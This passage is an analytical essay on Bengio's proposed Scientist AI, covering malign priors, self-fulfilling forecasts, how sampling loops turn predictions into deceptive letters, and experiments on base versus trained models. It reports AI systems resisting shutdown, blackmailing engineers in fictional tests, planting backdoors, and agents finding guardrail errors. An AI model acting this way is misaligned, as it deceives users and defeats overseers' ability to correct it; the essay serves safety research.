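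A more promising check is to ask about the theory itself. Its posterior weight depends on its length and its fit to the data, and the beings cannot set that weight by broadcasting a false answer. Bengio and colleagues note that one could extend their framework to cover such questions. Someone would still have to recognise from a program's code that it contained scheming inhabitants.

A different kind of guardrail, described in *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on related work by Bengio and others, might also help. It uses the highest risk given by any theory with a high posterior probability. Suppose a theory controlled by the beings has a weight of 0.9 and puts the risk of an action at zero, while an honest theory has a weight of 0.1 and puts it at 0.8. The average is only 0.08, but the highest is 0.8, so the guardrail would block the action. According to the note, the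 guarantee fails entirely if the true theory is not among those the system considers. The beings could also raise false alarms to make the guardrail block harmless actions.

Opinion on the argument is divided. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth gives it some credence because Solomonoff's method does not account for the predictor being part of the universe, though Wyeth still has many reservations. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), David Matolcsi holds that a more general argument works without the Solomonoff prior. If so, choosing a different prior might not remove the problem.

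The argument applies to text prediction at least as well as to the Scientist AI. Xu's example is a person typing, and *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* uses a person who thinks for a year in a sealed room while a predictor forecasts the result. At the exact optimum, however, the text distribution has an advantage over the posterior. It consists of the real probabilities of the text's source, so beings in another universe have no influence on it unless they really wrote some of the text. The posterior always gives some weight to false theories that fit the data so far.

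No developer has access to the exact text distribution, though. A network trained on a finite corpus has to fill the gaps, and its inductive biases act as a prior. If they favoured short programs regardless of running time, the same problem would arise. Current networks do a limited amount of computation for each token and cannot simulate a universe, so both predictors are safe from this problem for now. The 2025 paper's point about computation, that a theory with hidden directives would use up resources it needs for its other predictions, is therefore a stronger reply than its point about bits. But that reply concerns real networks, and the argument from a unique optimum was supposed to establish that the ideal they approach is safe.

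### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Even a posterior free of scheming beings leaves a choice open when publishing an answer affects whether it comes true. In the 2026 paper, Definition 3.41 says when a published answer is consistent with its own effects:

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q))

Here Q is the trained predictor and Q̃ is the answer the system releases. The term "do" means that someone sets the released answer to q. The predictor then estimates the probability of y, taking into account the effects of releasing q. The condition holds if this estimate equals q, in which case q is called a fixed point.

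Suppose depositors ignore any forecast that puts a bank's probability of failure at 0.20 or less, and the bank then fails with probability 0.02. If the forecast is 0.80 or more, they panic, and the bank fails with probability 0.95. Between 0.20 and 0.80, the actual probability of failure rises linearly with the forecast.

| Published forecast | Resulting probability of failure | Fixed point? |
|---|---|---|
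| 0.02 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 0.30 | 0.175 | No |
| 0.527 | 0.527 | Yes |
| 0.70 | 0.795 | No |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | Yes |

Three forecasts are therefore accurate once published, and they lead to very different outcomes for the bank. Other cases can have many more such forecasts. In the 2026 paper's example of a number that moves up or down, every forecast from 0.25 to 0.75 is a fixed point.

In other cases, no published forecast is right. If the central bank rescues the bank whenever the forecast probability of failure is 0.50 or higher, the actual probability might be 0.1 with a rescue and 0.9 without one. Bengio and colleagues suggest publishing the forecast closest to the probability it produces, but here even the best choice, 0.50, is off by 0.4.

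They point out that the posterior is still unambiguous, because it gives exactly one probability of failure for each forecast that someone might publish, as the middle column of the table shows. Ambiguity arises only when something has to choose a row. The design leaves that choice to the scaffold, which must use explicit, audited criteria under Requirement 5.19. It may choose the forecast with the smallest mismatch, or the one with the lowest predicted probability of a specified harm. Under the second criterion, if a bank failure counts as a harm, the scaffold would publish 0.02, and the bank would probably survive.

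This is a sensible answer to the worry about hidden goals, since anyone who inspects the code can see why the system published 0.02. But the system has still chosen its answer for its effects. The argument from a unique optimum was supposed to show that a predictor has no such choice. For published forecasts, it shows only that the choice is made outside the network, so the safety of the choice depends on the criteria used to make it. Bengio and colleagues (2025) worried about forecasts that influence elections. If two forecasts of an election were both self-consistent and neither result counted as a harm, a rule about harm could not be used to choose between them, and whatever broke the tie could determine who won.

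The system could withhold its forecast instead. The 2026 safety analysis assumes that silence is the cautious option, and Bengio and colleagues say that cases where silence has its own risks need separate treatment. The bank could easily be such a case, because if the system published a forecast every week and then suddenly stopped, depositors might take the silence as a warning.

The 2025 plan to ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer also has a limit. Suppose the probability of failure without any forecast is 0.60. That answer is correct, but publishing it raises the probability to 0.64. A naive forecaster who then published 0.64 and kept correcting the figure would pass through 0.70 and 0.80 and end at 0.95. Starting from 0.50, the same procedure ends at 0.02. Repeated correction can therefore lead to either outcome without any preference, so an outcome that looks steered is not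 proof of a goal. The critic on the forum also objected that these hypothetical questions fail if copies of the system collude.

Consequence-invariant training does not help with the bank, because the bank's failure and its survival are not symmetric outcomes. The Scientist AI would need examples to predict the effects of its own answers at all. Bengio and colleagues (2026) suggest setting up small, artificial situations in which forecasts influence events and adding the results to the training data.

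Next-token predictors have no equivalent of "do". If a program samples the sentence "The bank failed on Friday" and adds it to the passage, the predictor treats the sentence as something a writer reported. It then raises the probability of further text about the bank's earlier weakness, although a random draw is no evidence about the bank's past. In the 2026 design, by contrast, supposing that the system releases a certain answer may change only the probabilities of later events.

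The text distribution is still unique, and it fixes how often an article about the bank will report that it is failing. But which report appears depends on random sampling, and if depositors believe the report, the bank's fate may depend on the sampling too. The sampled article can also serve its writer's interests, because some of the people who write that a bank is failing have bet against its shares, and an optimal next-token predictor reproduces their articles as often as they occur.

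## Whether questions about people bring simulated agents back

If a user asks a Scientist AI whether a bank will fail, it returns only a probability, not a journalist's article. But the user could also ask what a journalist would write about the bank, and the posterior assigns probabilities to those articles too. A system that predicts the world has to predict the people in it, including those who plan and lie.

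### Four kinds of question

Suppose a pensioner receives a letter from a stranger who wants money for an operation. Someone could ask a predictor four kinds of question about the letter.

| Kind of question | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fact question | Does the sender need an operation? | The probability that a statement about the world is true |
| Mind question | Does the sender intend to keep the money? | The probability that someone has a certain intention or belief |
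| Text question | Which word comes next in the letter? | A probability for each word |
| Goal question | Which letter would get the pensioner to pay? | The probability that each letter succeeds |

Questions about what a person thinks or intends are fairly harmless, even though they are about agents. A system that gives a probability of 0.85 that the sender is lying is not saying what a swindler would say. Accuracy is harder to achieve, because the data never contain a verified answer to such a question. Bengio and colleagues (2026) class intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, but they argue that training can still get the system to give the right probability. Even if nobody ever finds out whether the sender is lying, "the posterior probability that the sender is lying is below 0.3" is a mathematical statement, and the prior and the data determine whether it is true.

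Text questions and goal questions are more troublesome, because a simple program can turn the answers into speech or action.

### Recovering a language model from the posterior

According to Claim 4.9 of the 2026 paper, a Scientist AI near its optimum keeps the predictive range of a language model, because a user could in principle recover ordinary next-token probabilities from its answers. The argument has four steps.

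1. "The sender wrote 'Please send money'" reports a communication act. It is true or false, so it has a posterior probability.
2. The sender wrote only one letter on this occasion, so any two complete letters exclude each other. The probability that the letter begins with "Please send" is therefore the sum of the probabilities of all complete letters that begin that way.
3. Dividing this sum by the probability that the letter begins with "Please" gives the probability that "send" follows "Please".
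4. Repeating the division for every word in the vocabulary gives the full set of next-word probabilities.

Suppose only four letters are possible.

| Complete letter | Posterior probability |
|---|---|
| Please send money | 0.42 |
| Please send news | 0.18 |
| Please call me | 0.20 |
| Do not worry | 0.20 |

The first word is "Please" with probability 0.80. After "Please", the next word is "send" with probability 0.60/0.80, or 0.75, and after "Please send", it is "money" with probability 0.42/0.60, or 0.70. A next-token predictor with the same beliefs about the sender would assign the same three probabilities.

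Bengio and colleagues call the claim an engineering requirement and have not tested it, but part of their case depends on it. They argue that the system will understand the sentences people type partly because existing language models do, and a Scientist AI would retain that ability. They can't rely on this argument and also deny that the system could predict text as a language model does. A critical forum post, *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, objects that training on human data leads back to a model that can play a malicious character. Bengio and colleagues concede in Claim 4.9 that the material for such a character is there.

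In one respect, the Scientist AI would even be a more versatile mimic than a base model. Users can steer a base model only by adding text, but they can also steer a Scientist AI by supposing facts that no text states. In the drug example, 61 per cent of sentences about a drug that fails say that it works. If the user also supposes that the author is a promoter, the figure rises to 95 per cent.

### How a loop turns answers into speech

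To generate text from these probabilities, a program gets the probabilities for the first word and draws one at random, say "Please". It then gets the probabilities for the next word, supposing that the letter begins with "Please", and draws "send". It adds "send" to the letter and repeats the step, drawing "money". The chance of these three draws is 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.70, or 0.42, which is exactly the posterior probability that the sender wrote this letter. About 42 out of a hundred runs produce a request for money.

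The predictor only gives probabilities, and the program only draws words at random according to them, but together they produce the messages the sender would write, with the same frequency. If the program also sends the result, the pensioner receives a real request for money.

The Scientist AI's question format slows the loop but doesn't prevent it. The system gives the probability of one proposed answer at a time, but a program doesn't have to ask about every possible token. It can ask whether the next token is in the first half of an alphabetical list, draw yes or no with the probability it receives, and repeat the process on the chosen half until one token is left. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this takes at most 17 questions per token, or about 5,000 for a letter of 300 tokens. A base model needs only one pass per token, but 5,000 questions is not many for a computer.

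### What still separates the two predictors

Like the Scientist AI, a next-token predictor outputs only probabilities and needs a program to sample from them. So if the Scientist AI is safer with people in its data, the reason must be how people use it and what surrounds it.

One difference between the Scientist AI and a base model is the default form of the question. A base model treats everything a user types as a question about text, whatever the user meant. A user of the Scientist AI can ask whether a drug works and get a probability without the system simulating a character. This also matters for open questions, such as what causes a disease, where something has to propose answers before the system can assess them. Bengio and colleagues (2025) suggest training the network to generate answers in proportion to their probabilities. For a drug that fails, a program that drew sentences in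 proportion to how often people write them would produce a false one 61 per cent of the time, while a program that drew answers in proportion to how likely they are to be true would almost never do so.

Being able to inspect the outer loop is less useful than it seems. The rule "draw a word in proportion to its probability, add it and repeat" would satisfy the 2026 paper's demand for explicit, audited criteria. But an auditor would find no aim in it, because the aim is in the probabilities, and the same code produces letters for swindlers and for nurses.

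The predictor's lack of memory between questions also helps little, because the growing letter serves as memory, as it does for a base model. The 2025 paper warns that feeding a Scientist AI's outputs back into its next question in this way could turn it into an agent. The paper also advises against mentioning the AI in the questions, so that a hidden agent couldn't use them to work out its own situation. This precaution is aimed at an agent in the network and doesn't address a simulated swindler, whose letter need not mention an AI.

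The guardrail makes a larger difference, but only if it checks the combined effect of the answers. Suppose the finished letter would raise the log-odds that someone defrauds the pensioner by 3, which takes a risk of 1 per cent to about 17 per cent, and the guardrail blocks any single answer that raises them by 0.1. Spread evenly over 5,000 answers, the increase is 0.0006 per answer, so the guardrail blocks none of them. Bengio and colleagues allow it to see earlier questions, from which it might detect the combined effect. Checking the whole letter before anything sends it would be simpler. The Scientist AI could do this by answering the fact question of whether the pensioner would lose money if the letter arrived. A base model would need another system for that check.

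### Sampled words as evidence about the author

Each time the program requests another word, it gives the predictor the words so far as if the sender had written them, though the program drew them at random. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) examines this kind of problem in sequence models, including language models, that are used to choose actions. It shows that a model that picks its actions by predicting what comes next can have delusions, meaning that it wrongly treats its own actions as evidence about its task.

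For example, suppose an expert knows which of two doors hides a prize and always opens that door. An imitator doesn't know, so it picks a door at random and opens the left one. If it then treats this choice as the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is on the left, although it has learned nothing. The delusion arises because a hidden factor, the expert's knowledge, influences both the expert's actions and what happens next.

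In the letter, the hidden factor is the sender's identity. Suppose the sender has a 0.9 probability of being a friend and a 0.1 probability of being a swindler, and that at some point a friend would write "money" 5 per cent of the time and a swindler 80 per cent. The predictor then gives "money" a probability of 0.125. If the program draws it, the probability that the sender is a swindler rises from 0.10 to 0.64. A second word with the same two likelihoods raises it to 0.97. After these two chance draws, the rest of the letter will almost certainly read as a swindler's, although nobody chose that character.

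Whether this is a mistake depends on what the letter is for. If it is meant as a sample of what such senders write, it is correct, because over many runs one letter in ten comes from the swindler. But if a real person has written the first half and the program is finishing it, the words it adds are no evidence about that person. If a system warned the bank about the sender because of those words, the warning would be unfounded.

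Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to treat the actions the model generates as interventions. The imitator then learns about the prize only from what it sees behind a door, not from the act of opening it. They point out that this requires knowing what causes what, and that the delusion doesn't arise when there is no hidden factor. Bengio and colleagues (2026) cite this work to support treating the system's released predictions as interventions.

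This protects the Scientist AI's beliefs about the real sender, but it doesn't stop impersonation. A program can describe a drawn word to the predictor either as something the system displayed or as something the sender wrote. If the system displayed "money", there is no reason for the sender's next sentence to fit with it. To get a coherent letter, the program has to ask the Scientist AI to suppose that the sender wrote every word, which it can do because the Scientist AI answers questions about suppositions.

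The remedy also depends on the system having learned the right causes. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that no amount of passively collected data can reveal causes without causal assumptions or experiments. For instance, if doctors give a strong drug to the sickest patients, those patients may die more often than others, and a system that missed this would wrongly infer that the drug was killing them. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before their effects and that people are usually right when they call something a cause. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the system could also learn from records of what any agent did and what followed. These records help most when they include experiments, because in ordinary life people choose their actions for reasons that also affect the results.

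### Explaining a person and simulating one

Predicting a swindler well might require the network to do the swindler's planning. But Bengio and colleagues (2025) hold that a system can model agents scientifically without being an agent. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio compared the system to a psychologist who hears a strange claim and looks for the beliefs, motives or culture that led the person to make it.

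Whether a theory of a person is enough to answer a question about them depends on how detailed the question is. If a grandmaster plays a beginner at chess, anyone who knows their ratings can predict the winner without considering any moves. But to predict the grandmaster's twentieth move, a predictor has to find strong moves in that position, which is most of what playing chess involves. Similarly, a theory of fraud is enough to answer "Is the sender trying to get money?", but predicting a skilled swindler's reply to a suspicious pensioner requires working out what would reassure the pensioner. Text questions about capable people are detailed in this way, while fact and mind questions usually aren't.

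The 2025 paper gives a reason to expect a system to use theories instead of simulations where theories work well enough. Quantum physics describes molecules more accurately than chemistry does, but it requires so much computation for large molecules that a system with limited computing power would rely on chemistry for them, and on biology for whole organisms. Similarly, applying the theory that "people protect their reputations" takes much less computation than simulating someone's reasoning, and it answers many questions nearly as well.

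The paper's argument against hidden agents is that their planning would use up capacity the network needs for accurate predictions. This works for planning that isn't needed to answer the question. But when the question is what a skilled planner will do next, the network gets the answer right by planning, so the pressure for accuracy favours it. The unique optimum doesn't change this, because it determines the probability but not how the network calculates it.

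Planning inside a prediction is not dangerous by itself. Cohen and Hutter's reply to Yudkowsky applies here too, since a plan that the network works out to predict someone does nothing until something outside the network carries it out. The Scientist AI also has an advantage if it uses its Explainer, the component that proposes statements to account for a record. "The sender wants the money for something else" can then appear as an explicit statement with its own probability, so a reader can see which motive the prediction rests on. But the 2026 paper also allows the network to answer directly, without such an explanation, and there would be good reason to use these quicker answers in a program that asks 5,000 questions to write one letter.

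### Fact questions that depend on people

Developers can't avoid the problem by banning questions about people, because many factual questions depend on what people will do. For example, an election result depends on millions of voters, and on candidates who plan their campaigns around what they expect voters to do.

The guardrail also has to answer questions about people, because the added risk from releasing an answer depends on what readers would do with it. A guardrail for a mental-health chatbot has to predict how a vulnerable person will react to a reply. A guardrail for an AI agent has to predict the consequences of the agent's plan, and Bengio and colleagues (2025) say that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards. A Scientist AI that couldn't predict schemers would therefore lose its main safety mechanism.

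These questions do limit what a simulated agent could do with the output. A probability rounded to the nearest per cent has 101 possible values, whereas each token of a letter is chosen from 100,000. A single number cannot contain flattery or an invented emergency. The number can still matter a great deal, as the bank forecast showed, but if the network models a swindler in order to produce it, the swindler cannot address the reader.

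Real agents could exploit an honest guardrail even if no simulation goes wrong. Suppose a gang credibly threatens to hurt someone if the system publishes an answer about the gang's finances. The guardrail correctly predicts that publishing would cause more harm than silence, so it withholds the answer. The gang gets what it wants, even though the system's only aim is to avoid harm. The gang's goal influences the output through an accurate prediction of the gang's behaviour, so better training would not remove that influence.

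### When the predicted author is a misaligned AI

The people in these examples have only human abilities, which limits the harm their letters can do. But the right answer to a text question can also be something no human would write. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Evan Hubinger and colleagues consider how to use powerful predictors for work that reduces the risk from AI. One danger they discuss is simulation risk, in which the predictor imitates a malign superintelligent AI because such an AI is a likely author of the text. They distinguish this from the risk that the predictor is itself a deceptive agent, and from the risk that the output is unsafe even though the predicted author is human.

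They point out that more ambitious requests increase simulation risk, because they require the predictor to suppose something less likely. Suppose a user asks for the text of a complete solution to a very hard problem. The predictor assigns a 1 per cent chance to the existence of a malign AI that could write it, and a 50 per cent chance that such an AI would. Without such an AI, people would have a one in ten thousand chance of writing it. The probability that the AI exists and writes the solution is 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005. The probability that there is no such AI and people write it is 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 0.0001. Given that the solution exists, the probability that the AI wrote it is therefore 98 per cent. For an ordinary article that people and the AI are equally likely to write, that probability would stay at 1 per cent.

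The user then gets the text such an AI would choose to write, perhaps a solution with a hidden flaw. The 2025 paper warns against asking an untrusted AI to design a safer successor, since the AI might propose code with back doors that people can't detect. A predictor that accurately continues this AI's code would write the back doors too, even if nobody ever built the AI.

This danger doesn't make the approach hopeless. Hubinger and colleagues, building on work by Lucassen and others, note that supposing a good outcome and asking what followed can do much better than merely hoping for that outcome. This holds mainly when the predictor assigns a probability well below 50 per cent to a malign superintelligence already existing.

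The unique optimum does not prevent this problem, which may be worse for the posterior than for the text distribution. The text loss does not determine the answer to a prompt that could never occur in the source of the training text, such as a paper dated 2035 when the corpus ends in 2026. The posterior does, and if the evidence suggests that misaligned AI systems will be writing the papers by then, the right answer consists largely of their writing.

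But users of the Scientist AI have more ways to notice. They can ask who probably wrote the text, and in the example the answer would be 98 per cent for the malign AI. Bengio and colleagues (2026) expect explanations to reveal a malicious agent that dominates the posterior. That is more plausible for an AI in our own world than for Christiano's distant broadcasters, because other evidence bears on whether such an AI exists. Users could also suppose that a human wrote the text without help from AI. Or they could ask whether a given solution works instead of asking about text, although someone would then have to supply the solution.

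Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose another defence, a guardrail that would reject any question whose premise has a very low probability. They intend it to prevent a system from exploiting ill-defined questions, but it would also block many requests with a high simulation risk. However, users hope to gain the most from those same requests.

### Questions about how to reach a goal

Someone has to put the swindler into the question when a program draws a letter from the Scientist AI, but a question about how to reach a goal can involve deception without mentioning a swindler. Suppose a charity asks how to raise a certain sum. People in this position choose between making an honest appeal and inventing an emergency.

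| Action | Share of people who choose it | Probability of raising the sum | Share among those who succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest appeal | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Invented emergency | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

If a program uses the predictor to find out what people in this position do and copies them, it lies in one case out of ten. If it copies what people who raised the sum did, it lies in four cases out of ten, because people who succeeded are more likely to have lied. If it uses the predictor to find out which action is more likely to succeed and takes that one, it always lies. The predictor answers correctly each time and doesn't have the goal of raising the money. The more the question emphasizes the goal, the less the result depends on what people normally do, and the less their decency protects against lying.

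Bengio and colleagues (2025) recognise this. They warn that a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent, deliberately or by accident, by running a program that repeatedly asks what an agent would do to achieve a goal and then acts on the answers. If the program also reports the results back, the system becomes aware of its situation. Base models can become agents in much the same way. They add that plans sampled for their high probability of success might resemble those of a system trained to maximise a reward, and that a goal that conflicts with the safety rules can lead to plans that exploit loopholes in them.

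Such plans can contain goals that nobody asked for. Suppose a project has a 0.8 probability of success if the system keeps running for a year and 0.1 if its operators switch it off. An accurate answer about which actions favour success will then rank preventing the shutdown highly. A program that follows the ranking protects the system, although neither the user nor the developers wanted that and the network is not pursuing its own survival. Staying in operation is a standard example of a hidden goal, and here it comes from correct answers to a goal question.

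*Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* argues that even one question can lead to an agent. Asked how to cure cancer, the system might list steps that include building an AI agent to find the cure. A person would still have to follow the steps, and the guardrail could reject them if it predicted the danger. But the post is right that a system without goals can still recommend building one that has them.

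### Building an agent on purpose

Bengio now plans to use goal questions deliberately. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that his earlier emphasis on a system without agency could have been communicated better, since companies want agents. He said the next step after a guardrail is an agent built from the same predictor. The agent would query the predictor for the probability that an action achieves both the user's goal and a safety goal, and select actions accordingly. The host pointed out that critics had once objected to the proposal because the system would be so easy to turn into an agent.

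In the charity example, a safety goal that rules out deceiving donors would remove the invented emergency, provided that the system judges deception correctly. Bengio is mainly concerned about the cases it misjudges. Neural networks always make some mistakes, and an agent trained separately from its guardrail could learn to find actions that the guardrail wrongly approves, much as people find prompts that get around a chatbot's restrictions. He thinks the guardrail has no hope of withstanding such an agent.

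His solution is to train one network jointly on both kinds of question, how good an action is for the goal and how likely it is to do harm. The network would also estimate how reliable its answers are. Training would then keep the agent from optimising its choices in areas where the guardrail is unreliable, and the system would reject questions when the estimated reliability was too low.

Bengio claims a mathematical guarantee that the probability of either the agent or the predictor achieving a "challenging and harmful" goal of its own accord would be exponentially small. He means a goal that a network with random parameters could reach only by extraordinary luck. Training starts from such a network and penalises departures from the posterior, and adding noise to the training would help secure the guarantee. The guarantee requires training from scratch, probably with as much computing power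 as the leading companies use, and it doesn't cover harm done by people using the agent.

The 2026 paper, published after the interview, proves its theorem only for the predictor and leaves the safety of agents built on it to future work. It also requires that a learned component that chooses an agent's tools, such as a database or a simulation, count a call as successful if it improves the predictions, not if it has a desired effect on the world. The analysis would no longer apply if developers trained the predictor on the results of its own actions.

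Extending the theorem to agents will be hard because an agent searches through possible actions. The argument for predictors is that serious harm requires many errors that fit together, and that few networks make such errors. But a search can find isolated errors. If a guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in a million, and an agent considers a billion harmful actions that would serve its goal, about a thousand of them will pass. Training the two parts together helps with errors that the network can recognise as doubtful, but not with those it makes confidently.

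The theorem also covers only harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause. That restriction is reasonable for a system that gives people probabilities, since a person usually decides whether to act on each answer. But an agent with access to bank accounts or laboratory equipment might cause harm with just one wrongly approved action.

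## What models trained on text have shown

Experiments on language models could show whether training on text alone produces goal-directed behaviour, but few isolate its effect. Most reports of deception or resistance to shutdown involve models that had further training, usually with reinforcement learning. None of the experiments below involves a full Scientist AI, because nobody has built one.

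### Why base models are hard to test

A base model asked whether it would accept being switched off might continue with a character's reply, a forum argument or a list of further questions. Many shutdown experiments also require a model to follow instructions and operate software, which base models do badly or not at all.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tests models with 240 unfinished sentences in eight categories, including power-seeking and self-preservation. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed one sentence with "end the friendship" after fine-tuning on secure code, and with an armed confrontation after fine-tuning on insecure code. A base model could take the same test, but a violent completion would mainly show that people write such sentences, which is evidence about goals in the target rather than in the trained network.

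Some early results link shutdown avoidance to training after pretraining. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Perez and colleagues reported in 2023 that larger models expressed stronger preferences for keeping their goals, and that models that had received more reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) avoided shutdown more. RLHF may have created this tendency or drawn out one already present from pretraining. The 2026 paper tested a small model by having it choose between KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios, and cautions that choosing KEEP does not demonstrate a motive.

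### A coin flip with something at stake

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, contains the most direct comparison of a base model with its further-trained version. The researchers wrote a message in which a person offers an AI one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers the first task, working out the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, while the second, writing a program to poison a city's water supply, is one of its least preferred. The message stopped just before the result of the flip, and the model had to continue it.

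Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued 88 per cent of the time with the side of the coin that led to the dice problem, and 1 per cent of the time with the other side. The effect persisted across 50 versions with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped. The base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically gave each side a probability of about 50 per cent.

Bengio and colleagues (2025) defined a goal-directed agent as one that breaks a symmetry by preferring one outcome to another, and a fair coin provides such a symmetry. By that definition, the further-trained model showed a preference and the base model did not. Most people would also rather see the dice problem come up than the poisoning, so the base model could have picked up that preference from human writing. If it did, the preference did not distort its forecast. This is good evidence that a network can learn to predict people with goals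 without those goals affecting its other predictions.

This was a narrow test of a single base model. The researchers chose the tasks based on the further-trained model's preferences, and the test would not have detected an aim unrelated to those preferences or one that affected only rare passages.

The result for the further-trained model is harder to interpret because the unfinished sentence was the person's, not the assistant's. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network may have acquired the assistant's preferences. It may also have learned to predict situations that turn out as the assistant would like, or the assistant's traits may carry over into everything the network writes. Only the first possibility would mean that the trained network has a goal.

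### Predicting and acting

Reinforcement learning also changes how well a model predicts ordinary text. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared the base models Llama 2 and OLMo with versions trained with RLHF, measuring next-token prediction on nine collections of text, including encyclopedia articles, news and conversations with assistants. The RLHF versions consistently did worse, even on conversations like those they were meant to produce. They generally remained behind even after the researchers fine-tuned both kinds of model on the text to be predicted.

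The RLHF models predicted their own output much better. On text they had generated, they gave their most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for base models. In a test with 100 continuations of each of 80 prompts, the most common run of ten tokens appeared in an average of 60 per cent of an RLHF model's continuations, as if the model were following an outline.

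Li and colleagues think this trade-off may be fundamental. An agent with a long plan has to be able to count on its own later steps, while a predictor has to spread its probability over the ways real texts might continue. If they are right, a model that acts well will tend to move away from the text distribution, and the argument from a unique optimum would then not apply to it, even if the argument clears the base model of hidden goals. But a model can be predictable without having a goal, just as a program that always prints the same paragraph is. The experiments also covered only RLHF and models that are now old.

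*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) examines whether better forecasts come with different choices of action. It uses 710 decision points from ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form. At each one, it compares the probability a model gives to what actually happened next with the probability it gives to a mismatched observation, and it measures the model's choice of action separately. It doesn't test whether a predictor acquires goals of its own.

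### Changing what the text says about AI

If the goals in a base model's output come from its training text, changing the text should change them. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One model learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from web text without most discussion of AI or text about evil machines and other hostile non-human characters. Two more learned from ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

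Each of the test's 4,174 questions began by telling the model that it was an AI assistant, then offered two actions. One action was "misaligned", meaning that it went against what the AI's developers would want and was useful for many different goals. In one question, the AI designs its successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The researchers drew some questions from articles about AI safety and others from textbooks. The invented documents covered only the situations in the article questions.

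| Training text of the base model | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would score 50 per cent, so the 45 per cent in the first row is not evidence that ordinary pretraining produces a general leaning towards misbehaviour. An average near one half could also result from strong leanings in opposite directions on different questions. The differences between rows are more informative, since the models differed mainly in what they had learned about AI.

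These results concern goals in the target. When the researchers changed the text distribution, the models' forecasts of what an AI assistant would do changed too. A model with no aims of its own would do the same, so the experiment does not show that any of the four models wanted to survive or gain power.

The experiment also complicates Bengio's claim that pretraining passes on human drives. The filter removed text about machines but left nearly everything people wrote about their own fears, ambitions and loyalties. Yet misaligned choices fell by about a third on the article questions and by nearly half on the textbook questions. Much of the predicted misbehaviour therefore seems to depend on what people write about AI. The remaining misaligned choices could reflect human drives, but they could also be errors, since a model that has read little about AI in such situations may not know what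 is at stake.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training, first on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action on 34 per cent of the article questions, compared with 9 per cent for the model whose pretraining included extra documents about well-behaved AI. So the influence of pretraining can survive later training. But the model given extra documents about misaligned AI was less misaligned after the further training than the one pretrained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour might make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

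The experiment had only one training run for each condition, and choosing between two written actions is much easier than carrying out a deception. It also varied what the documents described, not how they were labelled. A closer test of Bengio's proposal would keep the stories about misaligned AI and present them to one model as records of what somebody wrote. If that model could describe the stories accurately and still answer questions about AI without adopting the villains' behaviour, the result would support contextualization.

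### The assistant as a character

Marks and colleagues argue that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, as janus proposed, and that later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. On their account, much of what a finished assistant does still depends on what sort of character the network has learned to put in that role, which is the kind of forecast that Tice and colleagues measured.

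In one example, Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". An AI that fills the world with paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI disasters, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's later training rewarded this aim. The example is therefore evidence that the network continued the prompt with a familiar villain from text, not that it has a lasting aim.

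Their account also explains why narrow training can have broad effects. When developers fine-tune a model to write insecure code, it may start saying in unrelated conversations that it wants to harm people. Someone who secretly plants flaws in code is more likely than other people to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious Assistant more plausible. If the training prompts openly ask for insecure code, writing it is no longer evidence of malice, and the broad effect disappears. Researchers found a feature inside GPT-4o that strongly controls the effect and is also active when the model processes quotations from morally dubious characters.

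*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to blackmail. In a set of fictional tests, Claude 4 models and others sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The Anthropic researchers considered three explanations. Training on behaviour might have accidentally rewarded such actions, training for other abilities might have generalised badly, or safety training might have left gaps in which the model fell back on expectations from pretraining. They now think the gaps were largely responsible, because safety training at the time consisted mostly of conversations without software tools, while the tests gave the models tools.

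Researchers trained a base model on fictional stories about admirable AI characters and then on ordinary chat transcripts, and trained a comparison model on the transcripts alone. The stories lowered the rate of misconduct, although they were not about blackmail. With a larger collection that also described the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, which the researchers take as evidence that reinforcement learning had not caused the misconduct.

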